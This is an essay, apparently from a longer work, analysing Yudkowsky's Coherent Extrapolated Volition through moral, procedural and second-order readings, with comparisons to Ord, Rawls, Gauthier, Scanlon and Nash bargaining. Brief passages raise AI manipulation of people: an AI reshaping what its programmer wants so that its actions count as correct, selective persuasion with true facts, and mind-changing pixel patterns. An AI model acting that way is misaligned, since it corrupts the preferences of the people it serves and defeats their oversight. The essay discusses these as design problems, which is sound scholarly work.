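Yudkowsky restates the problem with two calculators. When somebody presses 2, + and 3, the first computes 2 + 3, while the second computes what it will itself output when those keys are pressed. The first is right only if it shows 5, but the second could show 5, 17 or minus 400 and be right in each case, because its output determines the correct answer to the question it computes.

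*Morality as Fixed Computation* argues that people resemble the ordinary calculator. Someone who wonders what to do is asking how to save her friends or how everyone can have more fun, and she may get the answer wrong. If she were asking what she will decide to do, any decision would be correct. The AI built to do what its programmer wants resembles the self-referring calculator, because it can make almost any action correct by changing what he wants.

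Now suppose an AI is meant to answer the ordinary calculator's question. The calculator can't display the question, because it has no access to its own circuits and the question is too complicated to print. The AI therefore has to find the question by examining the circuits, and then answer it. Rewarding the AI for matching whatever the calculator displays would fail, because it would recreate the self-referring calculator. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to build an AI that avoids this shortcut, and says he is still working out some of the issues.

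This is the clearest link between his theory of rightness and CEV. A programmer who can't write down what is right might get an AI to find it in people. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a repost of another of the 2008 essays, describes CEV as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. It also gives the practical reason that nobody is clever enough to program morality by hand with acceptable accuracy.

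A version of the calculator problem already appears in the 2004 essay. CEV is meant to predict what people will come to value or regret, but the AI's actions will partly determine what people value later. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still thinking about how to order the steps so that the calculation wouldn't become an infinite loop.

Commenters on the 2008 post asked what would happen if the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogrammed everybody to enjoy murder. The example raises the question of whether the AI should extrapolate humanity once, when it starts, or keep updating as people change. If rightness is a fixed computation, later tampering shouldn't count. The 2004 proposal is less definite, since it allows humanity's CEV to change as people make decisions that are still open. Waiting for those decisions makes sense if the aim is to let people decide their own future, but it is harder to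 see why they should change the answer if the AI is trying to compute a standard that was in people all along.

### Toby Ord's questions

*Morality as Fixed Computation* was a reply to the moral philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's theory as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Ord meant "fully informed" to cover moral arguments as well as facts. Yudkowsky rejected the summary, although it looks fair for a theory on which our present values approximate the ones we would have after hearing all the facts and arguments.

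Yudkowsky objects that Ord's sentence is about the speaker's own choices. If somebody slips the speaker the pill, the sentence becomes about what the altered speaker would attempt, and no matter how much information the speaker has, it might not undo the pill's effect. He proposes instead that "I should X" means that X answers a question such as "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", with perhaps a thousand other parts. The question does not refer to what the speaker would choose.

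Ord was glad that his summary had failed, because he thought the view it described was false. But he wanted to know the origin of Q_P, the question that a person P is asking when she wonders what she should do. Is Q_P the question of what P would want if she were fully informed? If her preferences change next year, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken at one of the two times?

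Yudkowsky answered that "where it comes from" could mean several things. Evolution and culture caused P to have Q_P. An AI could obtain a copy of Q_P by examining her brain. P can justify a particular guess about what is good only by appealing to Q_P itself. He also distinguished Q_P, the starting state with its built-in responses to argument, from EV_Q_P, the result of extrapolating it.

Ord gave the simple case of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other arguments would ever change her values. Ord asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary contains both her present selfishness and her openness to those arguments, while EV_Q_Mary might well be about everyone's pleasure. He thought the ordinary word "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary.

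Ord had already said that his own summary gave the same answer, so he and Yudkowsky agree about Mary as she is, but they would disagree if somebody drugged her so that the arguments no longer moved her. Taken literally, Ord's formula would then imply that Mary should look after herself. Yudkowsky would say that the drug has harmed her, and that something other than "should" now directs her actions.

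Ord asked Yudkowsky whether two good changes in a person's values could add up to a bad one. Suppose that Mary's present values approve of the values she will have next year, and those approve of the values she will have the year after, but her present values don't approve of the last set. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. That answer is reasonable for the Greeks, but a series of small steps, each acceptable by the values held just before it, could also lead somewhere dreadful. The theory needs a way to distinguish such a series from progress.

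Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky might distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts, because it could choose which facts to mention and when. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a problem, adding that people aren't very coherent and might reach different conclusions if they heard the same things in a different order. Somebody has to choose a method of extrapolation, and he conceded that the choice is open to moral challenge. He tentatively suggested having the AI search through all the orders in which a person might hear the arguments, then seeing how far the results agree.

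### A word that our values attach to a standard

The economist Robin Hanson, on whose blog the series appeared, thought Yudkowsky should summarize his position in a few sentences, as intellectuals usually do. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory needed a summary, but said in the comments on *The Meaning of Right* that he preferred to write first and summarize later.

Philosophers of language distinguish between what determines which thing a word names and what the word means. Suppose someone introduces the word "blue" by pointing to the sky at noon. The sky determines which colour the word names, but "blue" doesn't mean "whatever colour the sky is". If the sky turned green tomorrow, grass wouldn't become blue. In the same way, a speaker's values might determine which standard "right" names without being part of what the word means. To call an act right is to say that it saves lives, makes people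 happy, and so on. If the speaker's values changed, the word as he uses it now would still name the old standard, and killing would still be wrong.

This explains why Yudkowsky was so unhappy with Ord's summary. Ord made the speaker's wants part of the meaning of "right", whereas on this account they only determine which standard the word refers to. It also explains why many readers felt that Yudkowsky had dodged their worry. Someone born with a killer's values would use "right" to refer to a different standard and could say truly, in his own language, that killing is right. Yudkowsky could call him a murderer and try to stop him, but they wouldn't disagree about what is right, because they would mean different things by the word.

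A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* imagined a less bloodthirsty pair. Bob's standard boils down to satisfying preferences, and Sally's to following rules that everyone could adopt. Both are rational and well informed, and neither will budge. Most people would say that Bob and Sally have a moral disagreement, perhaps a permanent one. On Yudkowsky's theory they have it only if the same deeper standard lies beneath both views. He thinks that there is good reason to hope for this among "neurologically intact" humans, though he doesn't claim that it is certain. (If he is wrong, much else in the case for CEV is in trouble as well.)

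The theory also does not allow that a person's deepest standard might itself be mistaken. They can misread it, reason badly from it or lack the facts, but they have no further standard to check it against. Yudkowsky accepts this cheerfully. He writes that he spent part of his youth prepared to obey some external morality, a "great light in the sky", and eventually saw that even if he found one, he would still have to decide whether to follow it.

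Some commenters on *Morality as Fixed Computation* thought that such a position is usually called moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Arbital gives it the opposite label, because it holds that moral statements are true or false and that wanting something doesn't make it right. Both labels are partly right, since there are facts about what meets the standard once it is in place, but nothing outside human values selects that standard over a paperclip-making AI's. Arbital concedes that such an AI makes no error of reasoning, because it does what leads to paperclips whether or not that is right.

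Hanson also questioned what Yudkowsky meant by arguments that would "sway" us. If he meant arguments that would sway us to act, then morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If he meant arguments that would get us to agree that an act is "moral", we still need to know what we are agreeing to. Yudkowsky replied that he would like a separate word for the part of our values that concerns other people and that we expect them to share. He noted that this part doesn't always outweigh our other values.

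"Right", as he uses it, covers all of a person's values, including fun, so it is right to bounce on a trampoline. This makes the moral reading much easier to accept, since CEV extrapolates love, laughter and naughtiness along with justice. It also makes the reading less distinctive, because "CEV does what is right" comes close to meaning that it does what people would most value on reflection. Someone who thinks morality limits what we may do, however much we want to do it, means something else by "right".

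### Reading the standard, or being it

This theory can be connected to CEV in two ways. The extrapolation might be how an AI learns a standard that it can't learn in any other way. Or the result of the extrapolation might itself be the standard, so that what is right for human beings is whatever their CEV contains.

The calculator story fits the instrument view, and so does Arbital's comparison with counting. Six apples on a table have no tags marked "6", and a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add an apple. Suppose a superintelligence could predict how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach if you knew everything it knew and could think very fast. You could learn the number of grains from its prediction, even though your brain doesn't determine that number. Likewise, if a trustworthy AI reports that you wouldn't want to eat cows after enough thought, you have learned something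 about whether eating cows is right.

The comparison is helpful, but it fails on the point that matters most here, because nobody can check an extrapolation of moral views against rightness itself the way somebody could check the AI's answer about the beach by counting the sand. Arbital defines rightness as a logical function "analytically identical" to the result of extrapolating our present way of deciding, which sounds much more like the view that the extrapolation is the standard.

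A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* wrote that the way to approximate the rightness function is to compute humanity's CEV, and that the closer an algorithm comes to doing this, the closer it should come to what is right. If CEV matched rightness exactly, the AI could still misread somebody's brain or run out of computing power, but a CEV that ran correctly could never give the wrong moral answer.

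Yudkowsky's other remarks count against so strong a claim. He told Ord that an AI would learn EV_Q_P within a framework of extrapolation that Yudkowsky had defined, and that any such framework is a guess. A guess can be wrong even if the AI carries it out perfectly. Arbital gives the example of patterns of pixels that change people's minds without being arguments. An extrapolation that allowed such patterns would still produce an answer, but the answer might be rubbish. We would call it rubbish because, by our present values, the patterns don't count as arguments. That judgment is part of the standard, so the standard can't be the output of just any procedure called an extrapolation.

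The better version of the moral reading is that what is right is whatever a correct extrapolation would find, and CEV is an attempt at that extrapolation. On this version, CEV could run as designed and still fail, because its designers might have chosen the wrong way to extrapolate people.

Even this version has a gap, because the theory of rightness starts with one person. Arbital identifies "right" with a logical constant fixed "for that person at that particular moment in time". CEV combines the volitions of billions of people and acts only where they agree. Reaching a single answer for everyone requires assuming that people's standards largely match or adding a rule for combining them, which the theory doesn't supply.

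### Evidence that rightness isn't the goal

Some passages in the 2004 essay are hard to reconcile with the moral reading. In one, Yudkowsky refuses to help people get certain things even if they coherently want them. If he believed that humanity's CEV defined what is right, he would have no moral ground for refusing, so he evidently doesn't let the combined volition override his conscience.

Yudkowsky goes further when he discusses whether an AI should act on individual or collective volitions. He says he might grow up to be one of the 5% of people whose settled philosophy is pure libertarianism, and might then find that he had thrown away the chance to free humanity. "The hell with it," he writes. "Better than being dead." He adds that he can't see how this differs from the other ways his morality might come to differ from the majority's.

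On Yudkowsky's 2008 theory, if his own extrapolated standard turned out to be libertarian, "right", as he uses the word, would name that standard. The AI would then be doing something wrong by that standard. He knew in advance that this could happen and was prepared to build the AI anyway. He says that the decision isn't his to make, and he doesn't describe the possibility as a risk that a better method might remove. That makes it harder for a defender of the moral reading to treat it as an ordinary risk, like those people accept when they choose a method they know may fail.

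In the same essay, Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of what to care about, and concludes that we shall have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He seems to mean working through particular cases without a formula, since he describes himself as chipping away at a question and says that there may be light within him which he doesn't yet see but would acknowledge if somebody showed it to him. The remark can also be read as saying that deciding makes an answer right, which would make people rather like the calculator whose answer is correct because it gives it. The later posts are much clearer that a decision can be wrong.

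Other writers have treated CEV and moral rightness as competing goals for an AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares CEV with an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right, and which uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Its designers wouldn't need to choose whose wishes to extrapolate or how much agreement to require. It would also do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated wishes were odious. But Bostrom notes that philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, and that an AI which did what was right might not give us what we want.

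Bostrom's comparison makes sense only if rightness and CEV can differ. Someone who thinks that moral truth is independent of human values will see two very different goals. On Yudkowsky's theory, there is no independent truth for the second AI to find, so it could only look in human beings. Arbital makes the related point that a programmer can't simply tell an AI to compute what is "right", because the word doesn't specify a computable question. Bostrom's list therefore can't show that Yudkowsky was aiming at something other than rightness, but it does show that a reader who rejects Yudkowsky's theory of rightness can't assume that CEV would deliver what is right.

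### A change of mind, or a different question?

Yudkowsky may have changed his mind between 2004 and 2008, which would explain the mixed evidence. On this account, he first devised a practical way to avoid disaster and later decided that it tracked what is right. He was willing to revise his views, and declared the 2004 essay obsolete while he was still writing it.

The texts suggest more continuity than that. In 2004 Yudkowsky already describes CEV as the end of a journey that began with the question "What should I care about?", and says that he now understands the nature of the question, though not the whole answer. He also says he made a huge mistake about how morality works at sixteen, when he thought that a powerful enough AI would need no moral guidance from anyone. The metaethics posts explain the view that replaced it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written after those posts, he cites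 both them and the 2004 essay to support his claim that nobody should build an AI that values a bag of things the programmers think are good ideas.

The two texts make more sense as answers to different questions. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky explains what he means when he calls something right. In his 2004 essay, he proposes what to build when the builder can't write that standard down, may have misjudged it, and is about to affect billions of people who never asked for it. His theory of rightness gives him a strong reason to extrapolate, because on that theory the standard is hidden in human minds, present opinions are a poor guide to it, and a short list of principles would leave most of it out.

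If coherent extrapolated volition aims at what is right, Yudkowsky has much less reason to extrapolate everybody. He uses "right" to name a standard that an AI could in principle find by examining him, so if his only aim were to do what is right, he could extrapolate himself and leave out the rest of humanity. Consulting other people could still correct for quirks and damage in any single brain, if they carry more or less the same standard. But that would be a reason to extrapolate only the people whose brains are the most reliable guides to the standard. Yudkowsky starts with all of humanity's billions, and the reason he gives is that programmers are ordinary people who haven't earned a larger vote than anyone else, not that including everyone makes the result more accurate.

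## The reading on which it is a fair settlement among people

On the procedural reading, the purpose of coherent extrapolated volition is to give people an equal vote. Someone who merely dislikes the result has no grounds for complaint against the people who built the AI.

This reading explains several choices that would be odd if Yudkowsky cared only about the outcome. One questioner suggested that a rare individual or small group might have a better vision of the future than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving the wise more weight, because "it smacks of disenfranchisement", and he thinks programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy. In his proposal, the programmers may switch off an extrapolation that is going badly, but they mustn't steer it. If their first design fails, they may try others, up to about three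 designs in total. He equates this with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and says they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen designs.

He objects to people using an accident of employment to get their own way, but influence that favours nobody doesn't bother him. The programmers' choices may have huge effects, he writes, but so may a bird chirping outside their window. He jokes about rolling thirteen dice to set the AI's random seeds and then auctioning the dice on eBay. When he calls CEV his attempt "not to be a jerk", he is describing how a programmer ought to behave, and the remark would still make sense if the resulting future were a bit disappointing.

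Some evidence counts against this reading. One of the designs he would try after a failure extrapolates an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism. That design would no longer count everyone's actual wishes, so he is willing to give up equal votes if they lead to a bad enough outcome.

Yudkowsky also wants a starting point that gives people no motive to fight over it, and this can conflict with equality. A country with a large army and a small population would have little influence if everyone had an equal vote, so it would have a motive to fight for more. Giving it more influence might be the surest way to prevent that. His argument that fairness and peace go together rests on two thought experiments, one about a man called Dennis and the other about unusually thoughtful terrorists.

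### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Dennis thinks it is only fair that he should own the world, and he objects that CEV treats him unfairly. Yudkowsky asks a bystander whether to listen to Dennis. The bystander can't usefully reply "No, give it to me", because Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so the bystander can only recommend a general policy. A policy of giving the world to whoever claims it wouldn't benefit the bystander, so even an utterly selfish bystander will advise Yudkowsky to ignore such claims.

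Yudkowsky adds that he has only heard people make this objection on Dennis's behalf, never their own, which means they don't have to propose and defend an alternative.

Dennis could get round the test by describing himself instead of using his name, for example by advising that the world be given to the tallest left-handed dentist in Leeds. It is easy to rule out a description that so obviously fits one person, but harder to know where to stop. Giving extra votes to people with doctorates, or counting only people who are already alive, also suits some advisers better than others without naming anybody.

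### Advice for an enemy

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote a superintelligence. He thinks they would most likely destroy everyone by accident, like any other careless team. But he also imagines an al-Qaeda team skilled enough to solve the technical problems and cautious enough to fear spoiling humankind's bright future. To them, that means Islam conquering the United States and then spreading across the galaxies. They share al-Qaeda's other moral views as well.

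One of these programmers asks the others to suppose that an atheistic American Jew were writing a superintelligence, and to consider what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. The programmer says they should follow that advice themselves, "for we too are sinners". A colleague suggests telling the American to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there, but the others point out that he would never do it, and that he might misinterpret the book if he tried. The advice has to be general enough to rescue people from errors they don't know they are making. To persuade an enemy to take it, they would point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

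Yudkowsky, who fits the description of the enemy, then asks what he would tell the terrorists, and follows that advice himself. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a better-informed one. They would want him to include the whole world, because they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everybody to accept Islam. He and they would let the medium-distance volitions decide what to do about long-distance ones.

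This is a good argument for including everyone, since neither side could persuade the other to accept less. But much of it is about escaping error, which matters just as much to someone who only wants the AI to do what is right. The agreement also depends on both sides expecting to win. In a later passage about letting someone look at the predicted outcome, Yudkowsky says he would advise the terrorists to set up many safeguards. He doesn't want them to find out "that we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle. If the terrorists would go back to fighting as soon as they saw the result, the arrangement has only postponed their motive to fight.

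Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people like Dennis and asks whether the people running the remaining, cautious projects would still have anything to fight over. He says he doesn't know, and suggests that as long as they don't know either, they could agree not to care.

### Two plans and four rules

People who agree to count everyone equally still need a rule for combining what everyone wants. Suppose an AI can carry out plan P or plan Q, or do nothing. The numbers are how much better or worse off each of three people would be, and we assume that each person's wishes match their numbers.

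| | Mia | Jon | Eve | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 9 | 9 | −6 | 12 | none, since Eve loses |
| Plan Q | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 48 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mia and Jon prefer P to both alternatives, so P wins a majority vote. P also wins 12 to 11 if the AI adds up everyone's welfare.

In a bargain, Eve would refuse P because she does better with no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that considers only options leaving nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. Among those, it picks the option with the largest product of gains, which here is Q.

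An AI acting on coherence would resist P, because Eve is strongly against it and coherence is meant to be easier to counter than to create. It might not carry out Q either. All three prefer Q to nothing, but Mia and Jon would rather have P, and Yudkowsky's rules don't specify whether this counts as disagreement about Q. If it does, the AI would do nothing, even though all three would prefer Q.

In Yudkowsky's example, a strong 10% counters a weak 60%. If the AI simply added up the strength of people's wishes, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much per person to outweigh the 60%. Because Yudkowsky makes blocking easier, a smaller ratio might be enough for the minority to stop the majority, though not to get its own way.

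All this requires a common scale for how strongly different people want things. Suppose the AI had measured Eve's wishes in units half the size, so that her numbers doubled to −12 and 6. Q would then have the higher sum, 14 to 6, although nothing about Eve has changed. The majority vote and the Nash product would give the same answers as before. Coherence has the same weakness as the sum, because the units determine whether Eve's opposition counts as strong.

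Baum thinks the passage about the 60% and the 10% hints at a solution to Condorcet's paradox. If three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. Considering how strongly people feel can break the cycle, but it requires the AI to compare feelings between people. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. Baum imagines one person who believes nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another who believes nobody may ever be stopped from driving as they like. An AI could find that these views conflict and are both infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of a view, but then it would misrepresent what these people believe.

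### Rawls, Gauthier and Scanlon

Several philosophers have tried to explain justice or morality as what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Yudkowsky's arguments resemble the best-known theories of this kind but don't quite match any of them.

The political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or their idea of a good life. Dennis wouldn't know that he was Dennis, so he couldn't recommend left-handed dentists. Under Yudkowsky's test, he knows everything about himself and only has to leave his name out of his advice. Rawls also hides people's values so that they can't tailor the principles to those values, whereas CEV starts from them. The veil might still justify choosing CEV as a procedure, but it isn't obvious that people behind it would want CEV. Rawls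 thought they would consider the worst position they might end up in and secure certain basic liberties before anyone voted. Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the first procedure, and says the terrorists would sharply advise him against it.

Someone choosing behind the veil could pick either P or Q, depending on how she reasons. If she didn't know whether she was Mia, Jon or Eve and reasoned like Rawls, she would choose Q, because the worst position is 3 under Q and −6 under P. The economist John Harsanyi started from nearly the same veil and concluded that people would maximize their average prospects. On his view she would choose P, because her average is 4 under P and about 3.7 under Q.

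David Gauthier, in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, treated morality as a bargain that rational people would make for their own advantage. His rule differs from Nash's but has the same basic appeal, that everyone has a reason to keep the deal. This looks close to Yudkowsky's wish to give nobody a motive to fight. But what people get from a bargain depends on what would happen to them without it. Suppose Eve will lose her home unless the three reach an agreement, which puts her at −10. Plan P now improves on that by 4, and the product of the three people's gains is 324 for P and 208 for Q. P is therefore chosen, and Eve gets the plan that is worse for her because she is desperate. Gauthier doesn't allow people to profit from having first made others worse off, but this doesn't help someone who has just been unlucky. CEV, by contrast, counts a beggar's wish as much as a general's, whatever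 either could do without an agreement.

Yudkowsky also expects that everybody will die without a well-designed AI. If no deal means −100 for each person, P again beats Q, but narrowly. When everyone would lose enough without a deal, Nash's rule gives almost the same results as adding up the numbers, so the right to walk away would do little to protect Eve.

T. M. Scanlon's theory, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), comes closest to the terrorists' search for advice that an enemy could accept. On his view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. Eve can complain that P leaves her 9 worse off than Q would, while Mia and Jon can each complain that Q leaves them 5 worse off than P would. Eve's complaint is the strongest, so Q looks easier to justify. But Scanlon cares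 whether people have good reasons to object, while CEV measures how strongly they would object. If a tenth of humanity still hated mixed marriages after every kind of extrapolation, CEV would count the strength of that feeling, whereas Scanlon would dismiss it unless they could give a good reason. CEV also lets many small wishes add up, which Scanlon's method doesn't.

### What people choose when asked for a compromise

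In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer compromises with the largest sum of benefits or the largest Nash product. They told American adults that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, which would affect three equally large groups differently, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two of the groups and by $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a product thirteen times as large. Other versions concerned waiting times, journey times and years of life.

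The two rules usually select the same proposal. With benefits of 1, 51 or 101, their selections differed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers used 18 of these, each in four contexts. They ran four conditions, each with 102 participants and 216 answers. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would have given about 72 each. When participants also had charts to help them compare the proposals, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The product was also more popular than a rule based only on the worst-off group.

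This is fairly strong evidence that people don't think of a compromise as whatever produces the largest total. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the researchers asked for the "best compromise", which may already suggest that everybody should get something. Every proposal also gave each group at least a small benefit, so the experiment doesn't show what people think of a plan like P, under which Eve would lose. Some participants also seem to have struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal and there were no charts, only 56 of 132 answers matched it.

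### Why Yudkowsky withdrew the compromise rules

"Compromise" is a slightly odd word for coherence. In a compromise, each side usually accepts less than it wanted. An AI acting on coherence extrapolates people's wishes, acts on the ones they share, and leaves the rest alone. If Israelis and Palestinians both want their children to be safe, an AI that keeps the children safe hasn't asked either side to give anything up. When 10% of people feel strongly enough to counter a weak preference held by 60%, the minority has something more like a veto, since it gets its way without conceding anything.

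Still, Yudkowsky himself compared his rules for balancing wishes to "a political compromise", and this worried him when he reread the essay. Humanity is supposed to be able to replace the initial dynamic, but he says compromise is almost impossible to get rid of "if you have to compromise on how to get rid of it". For example, the initial dynamic might require the AI to compromise between opposing wishes, including wishes about the dynamic itself. If nine people in ten want to abolish this requirement and the tenth wants to keep it, the AI has to compromise between them, so it relaxes the requirement only a little. The next attempt to abolish it runs into the same problem.

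The United States Senate shows how this can happen. As Baum mentions, the compromise of 1787 gave every state two senators, whatever its population, to protect the interests of the small states. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the large states can't undo the bargain unless the small ones agree, which the small ones have little reason to do.

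Yudkowsky therefore decided that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely. He would like to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for changing rules. He would have the initial dynamic balance wishes only if this didn't make improvements too difficult.

His argument is sound as far as it goes, but abolishing compromise can be just as hard to reverse. If Mia and Jon are allowed to rewrite the procedure, they can exclude Eve, and she can't then vote herself back in. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might do this to the other 20%. The change also removes much of what made CEV look like a settlement. Everyone's wishes still go into the first procedure on the same terms, but a large enough agreement can then change those terms, so people are guaranteed an equal hearing, which is much less than a compromise.

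In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed something closer to a settlement. Their "coherent blended volition" combines the essential parts of people's differing views into a new whole that is compact and harmonious. They stress that the blend isn't an average, and everyone has to agree that it has kept enough of their own view. Their example is South Africa's search for a peaceful way out of apartheid, in which all sides had to live with the result. People would do the blending themselves, with the help of new internet tools, in long conversations with people they wouldn't normally associate with. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that extrapolated wishes will converge, and they think any program for extrapolating them would depend on too many subtle human judgments.

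Real people have to accept the blend, so it has a better claim than CEV to be a settlement. But this requirement also lets anybody hold out, and Dennis will never agree that a blend has kept enough of his view. Goertzel and Pitt admit that people sometimes have to agree to disagree, but that doesn't help an AI that needs a goal. Their preference for a compact and elegant result may also be unfair, since an awkward minority view is the easiest to leave out.

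### Three people and a pie

Dennis would object to all of these arrangements. If fairness means finding terms that everyone accepts, he can prevent it just by refusing. Yudkowsky (2008) took up this problem in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue about three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who find a blueberry pie in a forest.

Yancy wants to give each person a third of the pie. Zaire, who is hungry, wants half for himself and a quarter for each of the others, and says this is fair. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie but also wants to settle the argument fairly, by averaging the three proposals, which would give Zaire 14/36 and the others 11/36 each. Zaire asks why his theory of fairness should get only one vote in three when he thinks it is a hundred times as good as theirs. Yancy objects that the average rewards Zaire for being greedy. One reader noticed that Xannon and Yancy could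 protect themselves by each demanding half too, which would bring the average back to a third each.

Xannon's method leads to an endless series of arguments, because people who disagree about the pie can also disagree about how to settle that disagreement, and so on. Yancy wants to avoid the series altogether by holding that an equal division is fair whether or not everybody accepts it. On this view, a society in which men got twice as much pie as women would be unfair even if nobody complained.

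In the comments, Yudkowsky says the dialogue is for people who ask "Friendly to who?" when he talks about building a friendly AI. He leaves the question open in the dialogue, but takes Yancy's side a few weeks later in *The Meaning of Right*. There, one of the three is a psychopath who insists on having the whole pie. Yudkowsky replies that fairness is "everyone getting a third of the pie", not whatever everyone thinks is fair. He says the others might avoid violence by reaching a deal with the psychopath through politics and game theory, but that this wouldn't be the same as agreeing about values.

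CEV resembles Xannon's method in that it takes account of everyone's views, including their views on how to count those views. But the argument over how to count them would never end on its own, so Yudkowsky ends it by giving every living person an equal place in the extrapolation. Dennis has no more say in this choice than Zaire has in Yancy's division of the pie. It is a moral commitment that the programmers make before the AI has consulted anyone.

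The procedural reading is still distinct from the moral one. A programmer can think it right to count everyone equally and yet build an AI that never looks for what is right. But she has taken a moral position, and she needs to decide how much of the future it covers. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a world in which some people counted for less, Yancy would call that world unfair even if the programmers had started it fairly.

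An equal share is also less simple than it sounds. Readers of the dialogue asked what would happen if Zaire's wife had baked the pie, or if one of the three had been poisoned and the pie was the only antidote. A related problem arises in the mathematics of dividing a cake. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's piece, equitable if everyone values their own piece equally, and efficient if no other division would be better for one person without being worse for another. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that two people can always find a division with all three properties, but that for larger groups there sometimes isn't one. People then have to decide which kind of fairness they want, which is not a mathematical question.

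### What the programmers decide beforehand

Baum argues that programmers must decide in advance whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. This is a serious challenge to the procedural reading, because if fairness means that programmers don't impose their own views, they will violate it with each of these decisions.

A fair settlement has to specify who has standing, meaning whose wishes count. About a quarter of the people now alive are under fifteen, and Baum points out that most democracies leave children out. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now living, but they can't vote and nobody can scan their brains. Animals have interests but can't vote either. If AI systems had standing, anyone could win the vote by copying them. Yudkowsky starts from the human beings who exist today and expects them to decide later whether to include chimpanzees, so the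 vote is equal only among those already included.

Measuring people's preferences is no easier. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which yearly rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, people care more about later gains than about present ones, and at an infinite rate they don't care about later gains at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured preferences. Extrapolation is supposed to clear up such inconsistencies, but programmers must still choose how to extrapolate, and Baum doubts that more reflection always improves people's views. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that human beings should stop having children.

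Baum concludes that consulting everyone can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He thinks the argument from fairness gives CEV only weak support.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. He claims that programmers needn't use their influence for themselves, not that they can avoid influencing the result. He writes that the first procedure won't mention Democrats or Republicans, or whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine. This is a reasonable answer to suspicions of favouritism, and it preserves a modest version of the procedural reading, on which CEV is fair if nobody has rigged it. But it doesn't help those whom the procedure leaves out. A programmer who counts only living humans may have no selfish motive, but the choice still favours living humans over their descendants and over cattle, who can't send Yudkowsky advice.

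## The reading on which humanity is left to choose the target

On the second-order reading, the programmers' decisions about whose wishes count and how to combine them matter less than they seem to, because humanity can change them later. CEV would then serve people's welfare, morality, or fairness only if humanity picks that goal.

Yudkowsky says he came to CEV in much this way. He assumed that whoever programmed the first superintelligence would have no special moral privileges, so he looked for ways "to refer the question back to humanity". For a long time he avoided asking what the AI's goal should be, and worked instead on how to build an AI whose goal people could correct.

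### A piece of code that humanity wants to run

Yudkowsky gives three versions of the question put to the starting procedure. The narrowest is which method of extrapolation people would want the AI to use. A broader one is what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. The broadest is a request to write code that humanity wants to run, and that code needn't be an AI.

If people would not want such an AI, it shuts down. Yudkowsky prefers a procedure that can replace itself to a list of principles with an escape clause, because the procedure doesn't require programmers to foresee what might go wrong. An AI committed to protecting people from harm has no reason to stop if they come to hate the loss of their liberty, whereas an AI running CEV should predict the complaint and change the rules before anybody has to live under them. In a stranger example, the AI predicts that people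 wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. It then stops, even though it had to predict them to discover the objection.

The case for asking humanity rests on how little anyone knows about the right answer. Yudkowsky guesses that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) reports little agreement on what moral structure artificial agents should have, with proposals ranging from the Golden Rule to breeding populations of programs for the "survival of the most moral". It adds that people can't observe the causes of their own moral intuitions. Even agreement on one family of theories would leave choices open. *Which consequentialism?* (2009), by the same three writers, discusses the many "free variables" within consequentialism, the view that the rightness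 of an act depends on its results. For instance, a programmer who wanted to maximize happiness would still have to choose between total and average happiness.

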